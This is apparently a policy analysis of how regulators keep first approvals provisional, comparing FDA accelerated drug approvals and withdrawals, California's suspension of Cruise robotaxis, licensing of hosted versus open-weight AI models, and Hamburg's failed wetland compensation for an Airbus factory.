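| Tibau and colleagues | 167, cancer, 1992–2022 | 31 (19%) | Median 3.8 years after approval |
| *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* | 57, outside cancer, 1992–2018 | 1 for lack of efficacy | 11.3 years after approval |
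| Gyawali and colleagues | 18, cancer, trial failed or unfinished | 12 (67%) | Median 1.6 years after the bad result |

Most of the approvals in the first two rows turned out well or are still under test, so the low percentages there don't show that the FDA tolerates bad drugs. The 18 failures are a better guide. By July 2021 companies had withdrawn 11 of them, the FDA had revoked one, and six remained. The two-thirds that had ended is well short of the seven in eight that the weedkiller example required. However, people dying of cancer lose more by waiting than farmers do, so a drug regulator can defend a lower figure.

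Two of the remaining six gained full approval. One was Avastin for a brain cancer, which the FDA accepted because the drug delayed progression, although patients did not live longer or better. In April 2021, an advisory committee voted to keep the other four approvals while the drugs' makers ran more trials. One of them, for breast cancer, had been withdrawn by September.

Outside cancer, about one in five follow-up trials did not meet the FDA's requirements, yet the agency had withdrawn only one approval for lack of efficacy by 2018.

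Withdrawals have become more frequent and faster. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count six withdrawals of cancer drug approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. They also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because a drug approved in 2020 cannot yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn.

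*Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 4,342 people with cancers covered by five drug approvals that companies later withdrew. Between approval and withdrawal, 26% of eligible treatments used one of these drugs. The share was 36% before the bad trial results and 16% afterwards. Doctors reacted to the evidence before the approvals were withdrawn, but many kept prescribing the drugs. They could do so even after the withdrawal, because the drugs remained on sale for other cancers. Gyawali and colleagues found that some clinical guidelines also kept recommending a use after its approval was withdrawn.

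### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress tightened accelerated approval in December 2022, too late to apply to Makena. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance document, describes the agency's new powers and duties:

- It may require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or by a set date afterwards.
- It must set the trial's conditions by the day of approval, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date.
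- Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish what they report.
- Withdrawal follows a faster procedure, with public comment, a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate.

Companies have contested only three withdrawals, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The time from proposal to decision was 11 months for Avastin, 30 for Makena and seven for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug and the only one of the three handled under the new powers. A seven-month procedure would have ended Makena's approval about two years sooner. But the drug had already been on sale for eight years when the results of its second trial came out, so waiting for the trial caused the longer delay.

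A faster procedure also helps only if officials start it. The liver drug Ocaliva received accelerated approval in 2016. Its follow-up trials had failed by 2024, and the FDA refused it full approval but left it on sale while considering more data. In 2025, after further safety problems, the company withdrew the drug at the agency's request.

### Cruise: suspended in three weeks

California let robotaxis operate throughout San Francisco in August 2023, and two months later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended one operator, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, according to Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023). NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the DMV had already halved Cruise's permitted fleet of 300 driverless cars in August, after one of them hit a fire truck.

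On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and trapped her. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later. KQED reports that the department cited the danger to the public and Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the crash. Cruise replied that it had shared its video promptly.

The wording of the rules did much to make the Cruise suspension so fast. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that where there is an "unreasonable risk to public safety", the department can suspend or revoke a permit immediately and for as long as it chooses. That test is as vague as any licensing test in this field, but here the vagueness helped the authority stop an activity rather than helping a company start one. Cruise could appeal, but its cars came off the road first, whereas Makena stayed on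 sale throughout its maker's appeal.

The suspension was also easy to carry out. Cruise ran all the cars itself and could recall them, whereas Makena had generic versions, stock in pharmacies and patients halfway through treatment. Passengers who could not get a Cruise car could take a taxi. A crash is also visible at once, while nobody can tell from a single premature birth whether a drug has failed.

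The DMV could restrict Cruise's permission without withdrawing all of it. It first cut the fleet, then banned driverless operation but still let Cruise test cars with a human safety driver. Officials who can take a small step are probably more willing to act early.

The decision did not formally raise the standard for anyone else. Waymo, the main rival in San Francisco, kept its permits and later expanded. Other operators learned that they can lose a permit for giving an incomplete account of a crash. That gives them good reason to disclose more, but it affects how they behave after a crash more than what they must show to get a permit. A legally temporary suspension can also have permanent effects. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

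### Hosted models and published weights

An AI model that people use through its developer's servers resembles the Cruise fleet, because the developer can switch it off or change it for every user at once, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. But any software that customers wrote with the model's help, including malware, will keep running.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that once people can download a model's weights, nobody can roll back all the copies. A website can delete the files, but others may have stored them or posted them elsewhere. Developers who build products on the model also inherit its flaws, and the original developer cannot make them install a fix.

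The developer can also no longer see how people use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial substitutes, such as hidden marks that help trace modified versions, checks on copies that others host publicly, and monitoring for abuse of the developer's own similar models. These may alert an authority to a problem, but they don't recover any copies.

An authority that licensed the release of a model's weights could later revoke the licence. Large companies would probably stop using the model, which would limit some of the harm, but criminals would ignore the order. Licensing the release is therefore close to the permanent approval in the weedkiller example, and the authority needs more evidence beforehand than it does for a hosted service. It could get some of that evidence by licensing hosted access first and deciding on the weights after some months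 of use. Hosted use would not reveal everything, because people who hold the weights can remove safeguards that hosted users can't.

The first release of weights also affects the next decision by changing the risk, an effect that has little to do with law or habit. If a model that can find software flaws is already on thousands of computers, refusing a second model with the same ability protects hardly anyone. An official would then be right to approve the second model, even if she thought the first approval was a mistake.

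### A bay that Hamburg could not replace

Hamburg filled in part of the Mühlenberger Loch for the Airbus factory on condition that it created new habitat elsewhere. The Ramsar Bureau (2003), secretariat of the international wetlands treaty, lists four sites for the new habitat and describes concerns about whether they matched the tidal freshwater mudflats that the bay would lose. The ecologist Dierßen had already concluded in *Ökologische und Naturschutz-bezogene Fragen zum Eingriff in das Mühlenberger Loch* (2001) that no real replacement was possible, because a habitat with different species and natural processes cannot serve the same function.

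One of the four sites was the Haseldorfer Marsch, and by 2007 Hamburg was looking for an alternative to it. The environment ministry of neighbouring Schleswig-Holstein described the search in a briefing to the state parliament (Ministerium für Landwirtschaft, Umwelt und ländliche Räume des Landes Schleswig-Holstein, 2011). Hamburg's planners examined 14 areas and found only one suitable, the Borghorster Elbwiesen, which are meadows behind a dyke. They planned to open ten metres of the dyke so that the tide could return. Residents feared that rising groundwater would damage their homes, so the ministry asked for pumps, a barrier and permanent monitoring.

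In January 2011, more than ten years after Hamburg approved the factory's expansion, the formal planning procedure for the replacement meadows had not begun. The authorities had allowed permanent damage in return for a promise of new habitat. Once the mudflats were gone, the authorities could hardly threaten to withdraw the permit, since closing the factory would not have restored the bay. Requiring the new habitat before the building work would have let them keep making that threat, though it would also have delayed the factory by years.

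### Decisions that relied on a withdrawn approval

Withdrawing an approval also ends later approvals that the law ties to it, but not those that only relied on its reasoning. When Makena lost its approval, so did its generic versions, because a generic drug's approval rests on the original's. FDA (2023) lists eight of them, all withdrawn on the same day. By contrast, a medical device keeps its clearance even if the maker of its predicate recalls that older device, and amyloid removal remained an accepted surrogate for other Alzheimer's drugs after aducanumab left the market.

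A decision to leave a failed drug on sale can also become a precedent. At the hearing, Covis cited two drugs, midodrine and the lung cancer drug gefitinib, that the FDA had allowed to stay on sale after their confirmatory trials failed. Gefitinib was a poor example, because Gyawali and colleagues report that the FDA restricted access to it within six months, although its maker took another eight years to withdraw the approval formally. The drug centre argued that both cases differed from Makena, and Witten based the recommendation on Makena's benefits and risks without discussing either precedent. Apparently, an authority with clear evidence of its own can set such comparisons aside.

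The Avastin brain cancer decision may be more useful to companies. Sarepta, for example, can cite it when it seeks full approval for golodirsen and casimersen despite their failed trial.

### Ways to keep a first approval provisional

An expiry date means the licence holder has to make the case for renewing an approval, instead of officials having to make the case for ending it. The EU's conditional approvals for medicines, for instance, last one year at a time. But renewal can become a formality, as may have happened with the Danish football clubs' one-season permission.

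A review clause lets the authority change the terms at any time. The clause in Brøndby's permit had little effect because the club never had to report results that might have prompted a review. California's worked because a serious crash attracted attention on its own and the DMV expected a full account of it.

Emergency powers can also fail when the public wants the product. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA bypassed the usual withdrawal procedure and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping its gene therapy for Duchenne. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the agency let shipments resume for boys who could still walk, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

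The evidence on duties to run trials is better. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer approvals that companies eventually withdrew had lasted a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval, and 7.3 years if it was not. Durations varied widely in both groups, and companies that start trials early may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that starting early speeds up withdrawal. The effect is plausible, though, because patients are harder to recruit once a drug is on sale.

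Deadlines matter less if nothing happens when a company misses them. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the US were past the time limit for their trials, compared with 4 of 78 in China. China's scheme is newer, so fewer of its deadlines will have passed, which may explain part of the difference. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* finds that the most beneficial drugs tend to complete their trials soonest, so an authority could reasonably count a long delay against a drug instead of extending the deadline.

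The FDA can withdraw an approval if a company does not pursue its confirmatory trial diligently, but such a drastic penalty is hard to use against a drug that patients want. Eteplirsen's maker missed its deadline for confirming that the drug worked and still sells it. Withholding payment had more effect in the one clear case, when Medicare limited its coverage of aducanumab, and nobody had to take the drug away from patients.

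A regulator can easily say that a decision sets no precedent, but judging by the three drugs that followed eteplirsen, saying so has almost no effect. A condition that made later applicants wait for the first drug's trial results would have been harder to ignore.

### What uncertainty costs applicants

The threat of withdrawal can discourage investment, but experience with accelerated approval suggests that large drug companies can tolerate it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that use of accelerated approval has grown sharply since the late 2010s, even though withdrawals also rose in those years. Manufacturers they interviewed largely welcomed the requirement to have a confirmatory trial under way, because it makes recruitment easier.

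Small companies have a harder time. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 Americans. The company dealt with four FDA review divisions between 2019 and 2021. The agency refused to review its first application. It rejected the second in 2025 but suggested that muscle strength might serve as a surrogate endpoint. Stealth laid off 30% of its staff after that rejection, applied again in August, and won accelerated approval in September.

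Much of that cost came from not knowing what evidence would be enough, rather than from the threat of withdrawal. Stealth is partly responsible, because the FDA had warned it before the first application that its evidence looked inadequate. But the surrogate endpoint that the agency suggested in 2025 would have helped the company much more in 2021.

The new rule on trials then created another problem, because Stealth had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling the priority review voucher that came with approval, and could not easily start the trial first. The FDA approved the drug anyway and required the company to begin enrolling patients in early 2026. The law allows approval before enrollment, and the next small company that has a drug for a rare disease but no money for a trial will probably ask for the same terms.
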